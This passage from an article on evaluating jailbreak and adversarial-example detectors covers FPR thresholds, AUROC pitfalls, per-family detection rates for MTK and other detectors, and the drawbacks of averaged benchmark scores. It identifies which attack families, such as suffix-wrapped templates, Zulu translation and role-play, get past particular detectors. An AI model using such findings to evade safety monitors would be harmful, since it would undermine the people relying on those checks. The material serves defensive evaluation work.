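A reader who knows the FPR can calculate the detection rate from the accuracy. If the FPR is 4%, accuracies of 90% and 80% on two families correspond to detection rates of 84% and 64%. The gap doubles from 10 to 20 percentage points because the benign half of the test set contributes equally to both accuracies. This calculation only works if both families share the same benign inputs and threshold.

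In 2017, Carlini and Wagner argued against reporting accuracy alone. They gave the example of a detector with 60% accuracy, which could be very useful if it raises no false alarms, or useless if it flags most clean images along with the attacks. On a test set split evenly between clean and adversarial images, 60% accuracy could mean 20% detection with no false alarms, or full detection with an 80% false positive rate (FPR). They recommend reporting both the detection rate and the FPR, preferably as a whole ROC curve, but at least the detection rate at 1% FPR so that readers can compare papers.

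A low FPR matters because attacks are usually rare. If one input in 1,000 is an attack, a detector with a 50% FPR raises about 500 false alarms for every attack, and one with a 1% FPR raises about ten. The 1% level is only a convention, and it may still be too high for an agent, because a task can involve many tool outputs and a false alarm on any of them can block it.

### One threshold for every attack

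Per-attack detection rates describe a usable detector only if they all come from the same threshold. A detector in use has no information about which attack family an input belongs to, or whether it is an attack at all, so it can't choose a threshold for each family. Applying several thresholds to the same score doesn't help, because any input that exceeds one of them also exceeds the lowest. The system therefore raises as many false alarms as it would with the lowest threshold alone.

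A team could run a separate detector for each family, but the false alarms would accumulate. Twelve detectors with an FPR of 1% each could together flag up to 12% of benign inputs.

Evaluators can avoid the problem by setting the threshold on benign inputs alone and counting how many attacks from each family exceed it. Detection rates can still differ a lot between families. Carlini and Wagner examined a detector that measures how much an image classifier's output varies when random parts of the network are switched off. On handwritten digits, it caught 96% of the attacks from two weaker methods with an FPR below 1%, but only 75% of those from the stronger Carlini–Wagner attack.

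### Five detectors and twelve jailbreak families

In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test of this kind on jailbreak detectors. They used four chat models (Llama-2, Llama-3, Mistral and Vicuna) and four detectors that read a model's internal signals. The detectors include a linear probe; GradSafe, which compares the gradients a prompt produces with those of known safe and unsafe prompts; and HiddenDetect, which measures how closely the model's activations match those that accompany a refusal. Their baseline was windowed perplexity, which looks only at the text and flags stretches that a language model rates as improbable.

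They examined the fourth internal detector, MTK, most closely. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*, designed it to work without any jailbreak examples. It has a reference bank of 800 benign prompts and 800 openly harmful ones. At each layer of the protected model, it sorts the bank by how close each prompt's activations are to those of the new prompt, then computes the average rank of the ten nearest benign prompts:

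r = 5.5 + (m₁ + m₂ + … + m₁₀) / 10

Here m₁ is the number of harmful prompts that are closer than the nearest benign one, m₂ is the number closer than the second-nearest benign one, and so on. If the ten nearest prompts are all benign, r is 5.5. If four harmful prompts are closer than all ten, r is 9.5. An anomaly detector fitted to benign prompts scores how unusual the sequence of r values across layers is. Zhang and colleagues expect a jailbreak to start close to harmful prompts and move closer to benign ones in later layers.

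In its own paper, MTK averaged an AUROC of 0.940 over ten attacks on Llama-2. One of these, GCG, appends an optimised string of characters to a harmful request. With a threshold set on 200 benign prompts, MTK caught 95% of GCG jailbreaks at a false positive rate of 5%.

Tehabsim and colleagues ran MTK's released code on twelve families of published jailbreaks, including optimised suffixes, translation into Zulu, role-play templates and persuasive rewording. None of the jailbreaks was designed to evade the detectors. The study used adapted versions of HiddenDetect, and of GradSafe on every model except Llama-2, so its results are not a ranking of the detectors.

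### Thresholds set on the wrong benign prompts

The 200 benign prompts in MTK's original test came from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions. Tehabsim and colleagues also set each detector's threshold on 200 Dolly prompts, aiming for a 5% FPR, and measured the FPR on ToxicChat, a collection of prompts from real chatbot users. The table gives the results in percent.

| Detector | Llama-2 | Llama-3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
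|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 23.6 | 11.6 | 27.2 | 25.2 |
| Linear probe | 19.8 | 12.4 | 16.6 | 16.4 |
| GradSafe | 7.8 | 11.0 | 30.4 | 26.0 |
| HiddenDetect | 7.8 | 6.8 | 2.6 | 9.8 |
| Windowed perplexity | 16.2 | 12.2 | 13.8 | 17.4 |

The researchers estimate that when a threshold is set on only 200 prompts, chance alone could push the realised FPR up to about 9%, but 16 of the 20 rates are higher. Sample size doesn't explain this, because MTK had a lower FPR when they set its threshold on equally small samples of ToxicChat. On WildChat, another collection of real conversations, 19 of the 20 rates exceeded 5%, and removing prompts with obvious jailbreak wording made little difference.

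The main cause is that Dolly prompts score lower than real users' prompts, so a threshold that suits Dolly is too low for real traffic. Dolly prompts are also part of MTK's reference bank and the probe's training data, which probably widens the gap.

A threshold that is too low also inflates detection rates. On Llama-2, MTK detected an average of 96.5% of attacks across families when the threshold was set on Dolly, and 57.0% when it was set on ToxicChat. In the family closest to the original GCG test, detections fell from 39 of 42 attacks to 18. The attacks and the detector were the same, so the whole difference came from the benign prompts used to set the threshold.

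*SpecGuard* (2026) found a similar problem with a detector of backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a trigger in the input activates. The detector's score depends on how often a large model accepts the words that a smaller model proposes. Even without an attack, the large model accepts them more often in structured tasks than in open-ended summarising. Triggered inputs still stood out on average in all four kinds of text tested, but a threshold set on one kind could be badly wrong for another.

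Updating the protected model can cause the same problem. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) describes earlier work in which probes kept an AUROC high enough to count as reusable on newer models, but on some of those models flagged more harmless prompts that sounded harmful. It proposes keeping a set of benign prompts and using them to reset the threshold after each update.

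### High AUROC, low detection

With thresholds set on ToxicChat, MTK's actual FPR was between 3.2% and 5.4%, close to the 5% target. The next table shows its detection rates at those thresholds, in percent. The AUROC column is for Llama-2 only.

| Attack family | Prompts | AUROC, Llama-2 | Llama-2 | Llama-3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAA | 500 | 0.942 | 11.4 | 0.2 | 100.0 | 2.6 |
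| Zulu | 500 | 0.902 | 3.4 | 75.2 | 68.8 | 10.8 |
| AutoDAN | 500 | 0.969 | 93.6 | 95.6 | 10.8 | 74.4 |
| nanoGCG | 500 (42 on Llama-2) | 0.914 | 42.9 | 95.2 | 87.6 | 92.2 |
| DrAttack | 500 | 0.922 | 58.4 | 86.2 | 12.4 | 78.8 |
| IJP | 80 | 0.981 | 96.3 | 93.8 | 93.8 | 72.5 |
| JailJudge | 500 | 0.895 | 54.8 | 87.6 | 55.0 | 51.2 |
| PAIR | 500 | 0.936 | 76.8 | 82.8 | 90.6 | 72.6 |
| TAP | 50 | 0.944 | 80.0 | 92.0 | 82.0 | 82.0 |
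| PAP, written by GPT-3.5 | 19 | 0.949 | 73.7 | 68.4 | 36.8 | 52.6 |
| PAP, written by GPT-4 | 44 | 0.951 | 68.2 | 72.7 | 59.1 | 47.7 |
| PAP, written by Llama-2 | 37 | 0.916 | 24.3 | 40.5 | 32.4 | 27.0 |

SAA wraps a harmful request in a template and adds an optimised suffix. In TAP, one language model repeatedly refines prompts to attack another. On Llama-2, the AUROC is almost the same for both attacks, yet MTK caught 80.0% of the TAP prompts and only 11.4% of the SAA prompts.

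The difference comes from how the scores are spread out. With an AUROC of 0.942, the average SAA prompt on Llama-2 outscored 94.2% of the benign prompts. The threshold lay above 94.6% of them, and most SAA scores sat close together just below it, roughly as in this sketch:

```
Benign  .:ooooooooooooooooo::::::......... . . . .| .  .   .
SAA                                       xxxxxxxx|x
        low scores                            threshold     high scores
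```

A slightly lower threshold would have let MTK detect every SAA prompt. At a realised FPR of 5.4%, it flagged 27 of the 500 benign test prompts and 57 of the 500 SAA prompts (11.4%). At 7.6%, it flagged 38 benign prompts and all 500 SAA prompts. TAP's scores must be more spread out, with most above the threshold and some far below it.

AUROC can't show this, because it isn't tied to any one threshold. If every attack scored just below the threshold for a 5% FPR, the detector would catch none of them at that threshold but still have an AUROC of about 0.95. Readers may expect a much higher detection rate from such an AUROC. If benign and attack scores followed bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.942 would correspond to a detection rate of about 72% at 5% FPR.

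Other families besides SAA also combine a high AUROC with a low detection rate. Tehabsim and colleagues looked for families of at least 50 prompts with an AUROC of 0.85 or more and a detection rate below 20%. They found at least one in 11 of the 16 combinations of internal detector and model. Nine combinations still had such a family when SAA was excluded, and Zulu was one of the missed families in eight of those nine.

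Detection was much worse at a 1% target. MTK's detection of SAA on Mistral fell from 100% to 0.2%, and GradSafe's on Llama-2 fell from 81.2% to zero. No internal detector averaged more than 41.6% over the twelve families. Windowed perplexity did poorly on most families, but it caught every SAA prompt on three of the four models at the 1% target because the optimised suffixes are very improbable text.

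### Ranking failures and threshold failures

A new threshold can't fix a detector that ranks benign inputs above attacks, as PIGuard's results on AgentDojo showed. *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations* (2026) shows how to tell such a ranking failure from a badly placed threshold. It trained probes to recognise hazardous requests on one benchmark of images and text, then applied them to another. The original thresholds, meant to give a 5% FPR, gave an FPR of up to 79.5% on the second benchmark.

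Setting new thresholds on benign inputs from the second benchmark fixed the false alarms, but the transferred probes then caught only 6.4% to 14.4% of the hazards. Even choosing thresholds using the test labels raised this only to between 6.9% and 14.8%. Probes trained on the second benchmark caught 34.4% to 88.9%, so the hazards were detectable, but the transferred probes ranked them poorly relative to benign inputs.

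Tehabsim and colleagues also found clear ranking failures. On Llama-3, HiddenDetect had an AUROC of 0.090 on SAA, so it usually scored SAA prompts below benign ones. The linear probe's AUROC was 0.586, not much better than chance.

They class MTK's misses of SAA on the two Llama models as operating-point failures because the AUROC is above 0.9 on both. A lower threshold would catch more SAA prompts but also flag more benign ones. On Llama-3, the average SAA prompt outscored only 91.8% of benign prompts, so catching a typical one would mean flagging about 8% of benign traffic. For a team that can accept only 5%, the misses are also a ranking problem, although it involves only the highest-scoring benign prompts.

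| Problem | Typical sign | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold in the wrong place | Realised FPR far from the target | Reset the threshold on representative benign inputs |
| Some benign inputs outscore the attacks | High AUROC, low detection at the target FPR | Accept more false alarms, or change the scores |
| Poor ranking overall | AUROC near or below 0.5 | Retrain the detector or use another signal |

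### Adding the missed attack to the reference bank

MTK's scores depend on the prompts in its reference bank, so changing the bank is a form of retraining. Tehabsim and colleagues tested whether MTK would catch SAA if the bank contained similar prompts. They replaced 200 of the 800 harmful prompts with SAA-like ones, none of which appeared in the test set. As a control, they replaced the same 200 with ordinary harmful prompts. They then refitted the anomaly detector and reset the threshold to a 5% FPR.

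Each cell gives the detection rate for SAA, followed by the average for the other eleven families, in percent. All figures are averages over three reference banks, so the first column differs from the earlier single-bank results.

| Model | Original bank | Ordinary replacements | SAA-like replacements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 4.0 / 61.0 | 0.0 / 55.5 | 70.6 / 56.4 |
| Llama-3 | 0.2 / 78.5 | 0.2 / 78.9 | 100.0 / 72.7 |
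| Mistral | 43.8 / 47.2 | 35.7 / 41.7 | 32.4 / 9.5 |
| Vicuna | 1.1 / 56.3 | 0.9 / 55.9 | 100.0 / 49.2 |

On Llama-3, the SAA-like prompts raised detection of SAA from 0.2% to 100% and lowered the average for the other families from 78.5% to 72.7%. The ordinary replacements had almost no effect, so both changes came from the kind of prompt added. The same trade-off occurred on Vicuna. On Llama-2, detection of SAA also rose, but detection of the other families was no lower than with the ordinary replacements.

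On Mistral, the change didn't help with SAA and cut the average for the other families to 9.5%. A team that checked only the newly added attack on Llama-3 or Vicuna would see complete success and miss the losses elsewhere. Rerunning every attack in the table after any retraining would reveal those losses.

Even random changes to the bank can change the detection rate. When the researchers redrew it at random and kept the test prompts fixed, MTK's detection of SAA on Mistral ranged from 0% to 100%. The 100% in the earlier table therefore came from one favourable draw. The median over 50 runs of the released code was 30.3%.

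MTK's published settings include a random seed for each model, which determines the bank. Among the 50 or so seeds that Tehabsim and colleagues tried, the published one ranked first in average AUROC on three models and second on Llama-2. They don't speculate about the reason, but randomly chosen seeds would be very unlikely to do so well. A typical run would probably give somewhat lower figures than those published.

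### How many attacks are enough?

The PAP family contains harmful requests that a language model has reworded to be more persuasive. MTK detected 14 of the 19 that GPT-3.5 reworded, or 74%. With so few prompts, the true rate could be quite different. The usual 95% interval, the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, is 54% to 93%.

*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) shows that this method tends to understate the uncertainty in small tests. In the paper's simulations with 100 questions, the method's 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. The method also fails when the observed rate is 0% or 100%. For example, a detector that caught 19 out of 19 attacks would get an interval of 100% to 100%, as if it could never miss one.

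They recommend a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, which for an observed rate d and n attacks is:

[d + z²/2n ± z √(d(1 − d)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

For 14 out of 19, this gives about 51% to 88%. For 19 out of 19, it gives 83% to 100%.

These intervals help show which differences between families are real. MTK caught 30 of the 44 PAP prompts written by GPT-4, with an interval of 53% to 80%, so there is no good evidence that they are harder to detect than the GPT-3.5 ones. It caught only 9 of the 37 written by Llama-2, with an interval of 13% to 40%, a clearly lower rate than for either GPT model. If a family's detection rate is near 50%, an evaluator needs about 385 attacks from that family to estimate it to within five points either way.

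The formula assumes that the attacks are independent, and often they aren't. All 500 of the SAA prompts make the same harmful request and differ mainly in their suffixes, so they can't show whether the result depends on the request. Tehabsim and colleagues therefore built another set with 850 different requests. MTK caught 11.2% of these on Llama-2 and 0.7% on Llama-3, much as before. Without the suffixes, it caught 93.5% and 96.9%, so the suffixes hid the attacks on these two models.

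### How many benign inputs are enough?

The threshold is uncertain too. A threshold set to flag 1% of about 200 benign inputs, as in Liu's AgentDojo test, depends on the two highest scores. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) acknowledges a similar weakness in its monitor for changes in a classifier's traffic. The monitor's alarm threshold is the 97th percentile of 50 simulated runs, so it depends on roughly the two highest.

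*Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (2021) gives a formula for the size of this error. If an evaluator sets the threshold on n independent benign inputs with a target FPR of α, the true FPR follows a Beta(ℓ, n + 1 − ℓ) distribution, where ℓ is (n + 1)α rounded down. For a 1% target, the formula gives these ranges:

| Benign inputs | ℓ | 95% range for the true FPR |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 2 | 0.1% to 2.8% |
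| 1,000 | 10 | 0.5% to 1.7% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 0.8% to 1.2% |

With 200 inputs, the true FPR has about a 9% chance of being more than double the target. This calculation assumes that the benign sample resembles the traffic the detector will screen. If it doesn't, as with Dolly and real users' prompts, a larger sample makes the threshold more precise for the sampled kind of traffic but doesn't correct the mismatch.

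Uncertainty in the threshold adds uncertainty to every detection rate in the table, and the Wilson interval does not account for this. For SAA on Llama-2, the Wilson interval around 11.4% is only 9% to 14%, although a small change in the threshold would have raised the rate to 100%. A better method is to resample the benign inputs as well as the attacks, reset the threshold each time and measure how much the detection rate varies. Bowyer and colleagues found that intervals from resampling are also too narrow in small tests, so they are likely to understate the uncertainty when a family has only a few dozen attacks.

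## What does one overall score hide?

Twelve detection rates for one detector are hard to compare with twelve for another, so most benchmarks also combine them into a single score. The usual choice is the share of all the benchmark's attacks that the detector flags. This is a weighted average of the rates for the separate families:

overall detection rate = w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + wₖdₖ

Here dⱼ is the detector's measured detection rate on family j, and wⱼ is that family's share of the attacks. The benchmark's author chooses these shares, and they may reflect only how many prompts were easy to get. In the jailbreak test by Tehabsim and colleagues, SAA supplied 500 prompts and the persuasive prompts written by GPT-3.5 supplied 19, but there is no reason to think that real attackers use them in that ratio.

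### The same detectors in a different order

Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 attacks from three families, and two detectors run at the same FPR.

| | Attacks | Detector X | Detector Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family A | 800 | 98% | 80% |
| Family B | 150 | 95% | 80% |
| Family C | 50 | 10% | 75% |
| Overall, weighted by number of attacks | | 93.2% | 79.8% |
| Overall, equal weight for each family | | 67.7% | 78.3% |
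| Lowest family | | 10% | 75% |

X leads by 13 points if every attack counts equally, but trails by 11 if every family counts equally. If the ratio of A to B stays the same, X leads until C makes up about 21% of the attacks. A reader who sees only "93.2%" can't tell that the ranking depends on how much weight each family gets.

Equal weights are less neutral than they seem, because the result depends on how the author divides attacks into families. If the author splits A into three variants with the same detection rates, there are five families, and X leads again by 79.8% to 79.0%. This can easily happen by accident. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), a guide to testing defences, points out that the image attack BIM is nearly identical to PGD. Listing both as separate families gives one method double weight. Duplicates of this kind don't affect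 the lowest rate.

The choice between the two averages sometimes matters little, and both can still be misleading. The next table combines the detection rates, in percent, that Tehabsim and colleagues measured for the jailbreak detector MTK.

| Protected model | Every prompt equal | Every family equal | Lowest family |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 51.3 | 57.0 | 3.4 (Zulu) |
| Llama-3 | 74.9 | 74.2 | 0.2 (SAA) |
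| Mistral | 61.3 | 60.8 | 10.8 (AutoDAN) |
| Vicuna | 55.0 | 55.4 | 2.6 (SAA) |

MTK looks best on Llama-3 by either average, yet on that model it caught only one of the 500 SAA prompts.

### When the attacker picks the method

An overall detection rate is the share of attacks a detector would catch if attackers used the same methods as the test, in the same proportions. For example, a team that sees mostly old jailbreaks in its logs, copied from public websites by people who give up when blocked, could weight the detection rate for each attack family by that family's share of the traffic and get a reasonable estimate of how many attacks will get through.

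The estimate fails once attackers respond to the detector. An attacker facing X has good reason to switch to C, which gets past it nine times in ten, whereas the best single method against Y gets through one time in four. Attackers can usually find the most effective method without seeing the benchmark results, by trying each one a few times.

The overall rate is a weighted average of the family rates, so no mix of these families can bring it below the lowest family rate. A different mix could lower X's overall rate from 93.2% to 10% without any change to the detector, but Y's can't fall below 75%.

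This is still only the worst case among the families tested. It can also overstate the risk, since C might be hard to produce or might rarely fool the protected model even when the detector misses it.

### Catching every attack on one item

The attacker can also try all three methods on the same harmful request and succeeds if any one of them gets through. The relevant score is then the share of requests for which the detector catches every version.

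The table gives only a range for this score. Out of 100 requests, Y misses 20 with method A, 20 with B and 25 with C. If the misses overlap as much as possible, they all fall on the same 25 requests, and Y catches every version of the other 75. If they don't overlap at all, they affect 65 requests, which leaves 35. In general:

1 − (sum of the miss rates) ≤ share with every attack caught ≤ lowest detection rate

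The share is between 35% and 75% for Y and between 3% and 10% for X, so Y is better on this measure however the misses overlap. If the misses were independent, Y's share would be 0.80 × 0.80 × 0.75 = 48%.

The range widens quickly as the benchmark adds attacks. If a detector catches 90% of items under each of ten attacks, the share it catches under all ten could be anything from 0% to 90%. Evaluators can calculate the exact share if they apply every attack to the same items, use one threshold throughout and keep the result for each item. This isn't possible with many collections of jailbreaks, including the one used to test MTK.

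Carlini and colleagues recommend the per-item score for defences in general. Let f be 1 if the defence withstands attack a on item x, and 0 if it fails. They advise reporting the first of these quantities and not the second:

- the average over items of [the lowest f over attacks]
- the lowest over attacks of [the average f over items]

For Y, the result for the worst single attack is 75%, and the per-item result is somewhere between 35% and 75%. Carlini and colleagues consider per-item reporting strictly more useful, although they concede that the two results are often very close in practice. Per-item reporting also avoids the unhelpful conclusion that one defence is better against one attack and another against a different attack, particularly when one of the attacks is weak.

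### What MEAD found

In *MEAD*, Granese, Picot and colleagues (2022) applied this rule to image detectors. They attacked each test image in many ways and discarded the versions that failed to fool the classifier. A detector got credit for an image only if it flagged all the remaining versions.

Granese and colleagues also widened the range of attacks by adding three alternative objectives. The usual objective in methods such as PGD is to increase the classifier's error. Two of the alternatives, Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence and Fisher–Rao distance, measure how far the classifier's output has moved from its output on the clean image. The third, Gini impurity, is highest when the classifier is most uncertain.

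Changing an attack's objective changes where the attacked images end up. In a small artificial example, the usual objective pushed points well into the wrong class, while Gini impurity left them near the class boundary. A detector trained on the usual attacks was 71% accurate on them and 62% accurate on the Gini attacks. One trained on the Gini attacks was 87% accurate on them and 63% accurate on the usual attacks.

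The main experiment tests five published detectors. NSS, KD-BU and LID learn from examples of attacks, and Granese and colleagues trained all three on PGD images. Feature squeezing and MagNet use only clean images. Each result is the share of clean images a detector flags when its threshold is set to catch 95% of the attacks, so lower is better. In the last column, an attacked image counts as caught only if the detector catches every successful version of it.

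The table gives these false-positive rates, in percent, for CIFAR-10 attacks that limit how much each pixel can change. Each figure is an average over several perturbation sizes.

| Detector | Usual objective | KL divergence | Fisher–Rao | Gini | All together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSS | 40.1 | 39.5 | 57.2 | 59.6 | 62.0 |
| KD-BU | 92.1 | 91.3 | 91.7 | 95.6 | 96.9 |
| LID | 56.8 | 57.6 | 51.4 | 79.7 | 90.8 |
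| Feature squeezing | 60.1 | 55.7 | 58.5 | 78.8 | 81.1 |
| MagNet | 44.6 | 44.1 | 44.6 | 44.6 | 46.1 |

None of these detectors would be usable at such a high detection rate, even against one objective. But testing with only the usual objective makes some of them look much better than they are. LID's false-positive rate rises from 56.8% to 90.8% when it has to catch every attack, while MagNet's barely changes.

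For four of the five detectors, the combined result is within 2.5 points of the worst single objective, which fits the concession by Carlini and colleagues. For LID, the gap is 11 points, probably because different objectives produce undetected versions of different images, so no single objective comes close to the combined result.

Granese and colleagues then summarise each detector by averaging over four groups of attacks, which brings back part of the problem. On CIFAR-10, MagNet's combined false-positive rates for the four groups are 93.7%, 93.1%, 46.1% and 45.7%. The average is 69.7%, which isn't close to any of them. MagNet has a lower average than feature squeezing (73.6%), but its rate on its worst group is higher, at 93.7% against 82.5%.

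### Which attacks count?

Some of MEAD's combined results are better than its results for a single objective. On another group of CIFAR-10 attacks, which limit the total change across all pixels, feature squeezing has a false-positive rate of 67.6% for the Gini attacks alone but 64.8% for all four objectives together. This looks impossible, since the combined test requires the detector to catch more.

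Granese and colleagues attribute such cases to the two figures covering different images. An image counts towards the Gini result only if the Gini version fooled the classifier, but towards the combined result if any version did. The combined test therefore includes extra images, many of which may be easy for the detector.

A simple example with 100 images shows how large the effect can be:

| | Images that count | Images with no missed attack | Score |
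|---|---|---|---|
| Attack P | 40 | 20 | 50% |
| Attack Q | 100 | 90 | 90% |
| Both together | 100 | 80 | 80% |

Attack P fools the classifier on 40 images, and the detector misses it on 20 of those. Attack Q fools the classifier on all 100 images, and the detector misses it on 10, all among the 20 where it misses P. Only 20 of the 100 images have a missed attack, so the combined score is 80%, above P's 50%. The upper limit given earlier no longer applies, because P's score is calculated over 40 images and the combined score over 100.

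The limit holds again if every row counts all 100 images. An attack that failed to fool the classifier then counts as harmless, so P's score becomes 80%, Q's stays at 90%, and the combined score is still 80%. This version measures how often the classifier and detector together let an attack through, while the original measures how well the detector recognises attacks that would otherwise have worked. Both are reasonable, but readers need to know which one is used and how many items each rate covers.

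### What per-attack tables are good for

A per-item score doesn't show why a detector failed. If Y scored 40%, its developers would still need the separate rates to see which attacks it misses and whether a repair for one attack family worsens detection of another, as happened with MTK. They would also need the results for each item to see whether the misses fall on the same requests.

Comparing attacks can also expose mistakes in the test. Carlini and colleagues list several relationships that should hold if the evaluator has run the attacks properly. A multi-step attack should succeed more often than a single-step one, and allowing a larger change to the image should never help the defence. An attacker who can see the model's internals should do at least as well as one who can't. When one of these relationships doesn't hold, the likely reason is a faulty attack or a defence that merely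 obstructs the attack's search.

Testing more attacks doesn't necessarily make an evaluation more thorough. Carlini and colleagues prefer a few varied attacks, each carefully adapted to the defence, to a large number of similar attacks run with default settings.

If a benchmark publishes a separate rate for each attack, readers can also apply their own weights. For example, a company that expects family C to make up a third of its attacks can recalculate the scores of X and Y.

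### The dispute over DeepSec

DeepSec, a 2019 platform for comparing attacks and defences on image classifiers, shows how averages can mislead. Its developers reimplemented many published methods, ran the attacks against the defences, and highlighted the defence with the highest "average security". Carlini (2019) objected in *A critique of the DEEPSEC Platform for Security Analysis of Deep Learning Models* that worst-case analysis distinguishes security from ordinary fault tolerance. On CIFAR-10, DeepSec highlighted a defence called NAT, which earlier attacks had already shown to be less accurate than a rival defence under every measure of distortion.

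DeepSec also averaged over attacks with different limits. Some could change every pixel slightly, some could change a few pixels a lot, and others had a limit on the total change. No real attacker would choose attacks the way this average assumes. Carlini explains that a robustness score of 60% would mean the attacker fails 60% of the time after picking one of the three kinds of limit at random, with probabilities of 50%, 5% and 45%, and then picking a random attack of that kind.

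Taking the worst case over all the attacks wouldn't fix this part of the problem, because many of the defences were designed for only one kind of limit. Carlini considers it unfair to test them on the others without saying so. A better approach is to report the worst case for each kind of attack separately. For a text detector, direct jailbreaks and instructions planted in documents could be two kinds. A buyer who faces both has to consider both results, even if the detector's makers promised to catch only one.

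DeepSec's success rates also had different denominators, because it tested a defence only with images that had already fooled an undefended classifier. Against one defence, the single-step attack LLC succeeded on 39% of 134 images, or about 52. ILLC, its stronger multi-step version, succeeded on 16.3% of 1,000 images, or 163. The defence therefore appeared to do worse against LLC, even though ILLC succeeded on more images.

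DeepSec gave no error bars, so readers can't tell whether small differences between attacks are noise. When Carlini ran DeepSec's version of the fast gradient sign method 16 times, its success rate averaged 32.7% with a standard deviation of 6.8 percentage points.

One of DeepSec's developers replied to some of the criticism on the project's GitHub page, in a thread opened by Carlini called *Attacks are not run on defenses in an all-pairs manner* (2019). The developer says the paper had stated from the start that its attackers don't know about the defence. The developer adds that the success of an attack adapted to a defence depends heavily on the attacker's skill, and that nobody can prove a given adaptation is the best one.

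In *PGD adversarial training implementation is incorrect* (2019), the developer admitted an error in one defence's training code but stood by using the same model architecture and training settings for every defence. Aleksander Mądry, whose team had developed the affected defence, replied that fixed settings can be a valid basis for comparison, but don't support broad conclusions if they severely weaken one of the methods.

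Neither reply mentions averaging. The argument for equal conditions justifies running the same attacks on every defence, but not averaging the results. The criticism influenced later work such as *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (Dong, 2020), which lists averaging among DeepSec's flaws and instead reports two complementary robustness curves for each defence.

### The case for a single number

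A single score is still useful. A company choosing a detector to buy, or a developer deciding whether to release a model, has to turn many results into one decision. Fixing the score in advance also makes selective reporting harder, because with twelve families and several thresholds, almost any vendor can find a flattering figure to advertise.

An average also varies less by chance than a worst-case score. The lowest of several measured rates tends to be too low, because it often comes from a family that scored low by chance. If a detector's true rate is 80% on each of twelve families, and the test has 50 attacks from each, the lowest measured rate will be about 70% on average. With 500 attacks from each, it will be about 77%. A worst-case score therefore needs many attacks from every family, or the families with the fewest attacks will often determine it.

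The worst case can also fail to distinguish between detectors. MTK's lowest rate is below 11% on all four models, and many other detectors would probably score near zero on at least one family in a large enough test. An average still gives a ranking in such cases, but all the detectors in it may be easy to evade.

These are good arguments for fixing a decision rule in advance, but the rule doesn't have to be an average. A release threshold of "at least 90% overall" would accept X, which misses nine in ten attacks from family C. A threshold of "at least 70% on every family, with an FPR of at most 1%" also gives a single yes or no. It would reject X, and it would accept Y if Y meets the FPR limit. The separate FPR limit matters because a score that mixes attacks with benign inputs can look good even for a detector that flags nothing.

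Biometrics already has such a rule in ISO/IEC 30107-3, the international standard for testing systems that detect fake faces, fingerprints and other biometric samples. Testers calculate the share of missed attacks separately for each "species" of fake, meaning fakes made in the same way, such as printed photos or silicone masks. The summary figure for fakes of a given level of difficulty is the highest of these error rates, not their average. Testers separately report the share of genuine users wrongly rejected. Under this rule, X would have a headline error rate of 90% and Y 25%. A laboratory can still make a system look better by leaving out a difficult species.

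### How MLCommons combines jailbreaks

*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) takes the other approach. It comes from MLCommons, a consortium that develops standard tests for AI, and tests whole AI systems rather than detectors, but it raises the same problem of combining results from different attacks. The researchers sent 264 harmful requests to eight language models, first in plain form and then rewritten by jailbreak techniques. They implemented twelve attacks but left one out of the results because their automated judge couldn't handle it.

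Each model's score is the share of all its responses under attack that violate a safety standard, with the eleven attacks weighted roughly equally. Across the eight models, the violation rate was 11.08% for plain requests and 18.65% under attack. The difference of 7.57 points is the "Resilience Gap".

The overall rate covers attacks of very different strength. Role-play and template attacks produced violations 35.7% of the time, and attacks that wrap the request in a structured format did so 32.8% of the time. Four other categories, including encoding tricks and direct orders to ignore the rules, had rates between 12.0% and 14.9%. An attacker who chose role-play would therefore succeed at almost twice the overall rate.

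Weighting all attacks equally can also hide a complete failure on one of them. A model that always resisted ten of the attacks but always failed against the eleventh would have a violation rate of 1/11, or 9.1%. That is about half the average for the models tested, even though anyone who knew the eleventh attack could get a harmful answer every time.

The benchmark grades a model by dividing its violation rate by that of a reference model. A ratio of up to 0.5 is "Very Good", 0.5 to 1.5 is "Good", from 1.5 to 3 is "Fair", and 3 or more is "Poor". "Excellent" is separate and requires a violation rate of at most 0.1%. The hypothetical model with one fatal weakness would be "Very Good" if the reference rate were 20% and "Fair" if it were 5%. The grade therefore shows how a model compares with the reference, but not whether either is safe enough to release.

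Averaging may also help explain why Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6 had negative Resilience Gaps, meaning they gave fewer harmful answers under attack than to plain requests. Maple and colleagues suggest several possible explanations, including that the models couldn't understand the disguised requests, that they recognised the jailbreaks, and that the judge made errors. Whatever the cause, a real attacker could still use the plain request when a disguise worked less well. If the benchmark instead counted a request as successful when its plain form or any rewritten version worked, the gap could never be negative.

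Maple and colleagues publish results for each attack category averaged over the eight models, and overall results for each model, but not each model's results in each category. A buyer therefore can't check whether a particular model has a weakness like the one in the example. They withhold these results partly for security, because attackers could use a detailed table to decide where to start, and partly because they don't think the measurements are accurate enough yet. On responses that people had labelled, the automated judge missed 16.4% of the violations and wrongly flagged 37.9% of the safe responses.

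Those error rates can't apply unchanged to the main results. A judge that wrongly flagged 37.9% of safe responses would report a 37.9% violation rate even for perfectly safe models, about twice the benchmark's overall rate of 18.65%. The labelled responses were probably harder to judge than typical ones, which makes it difficult to correct the overall rate for the judge's mistakes. Correcting the rate for any one attack is harder still, because mistakes may be more common on some attacks than on others. Maple and colleagues plan to publish detailed results for each model once they can give margins of error.

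## Does a higher detection rate mean a safer system?

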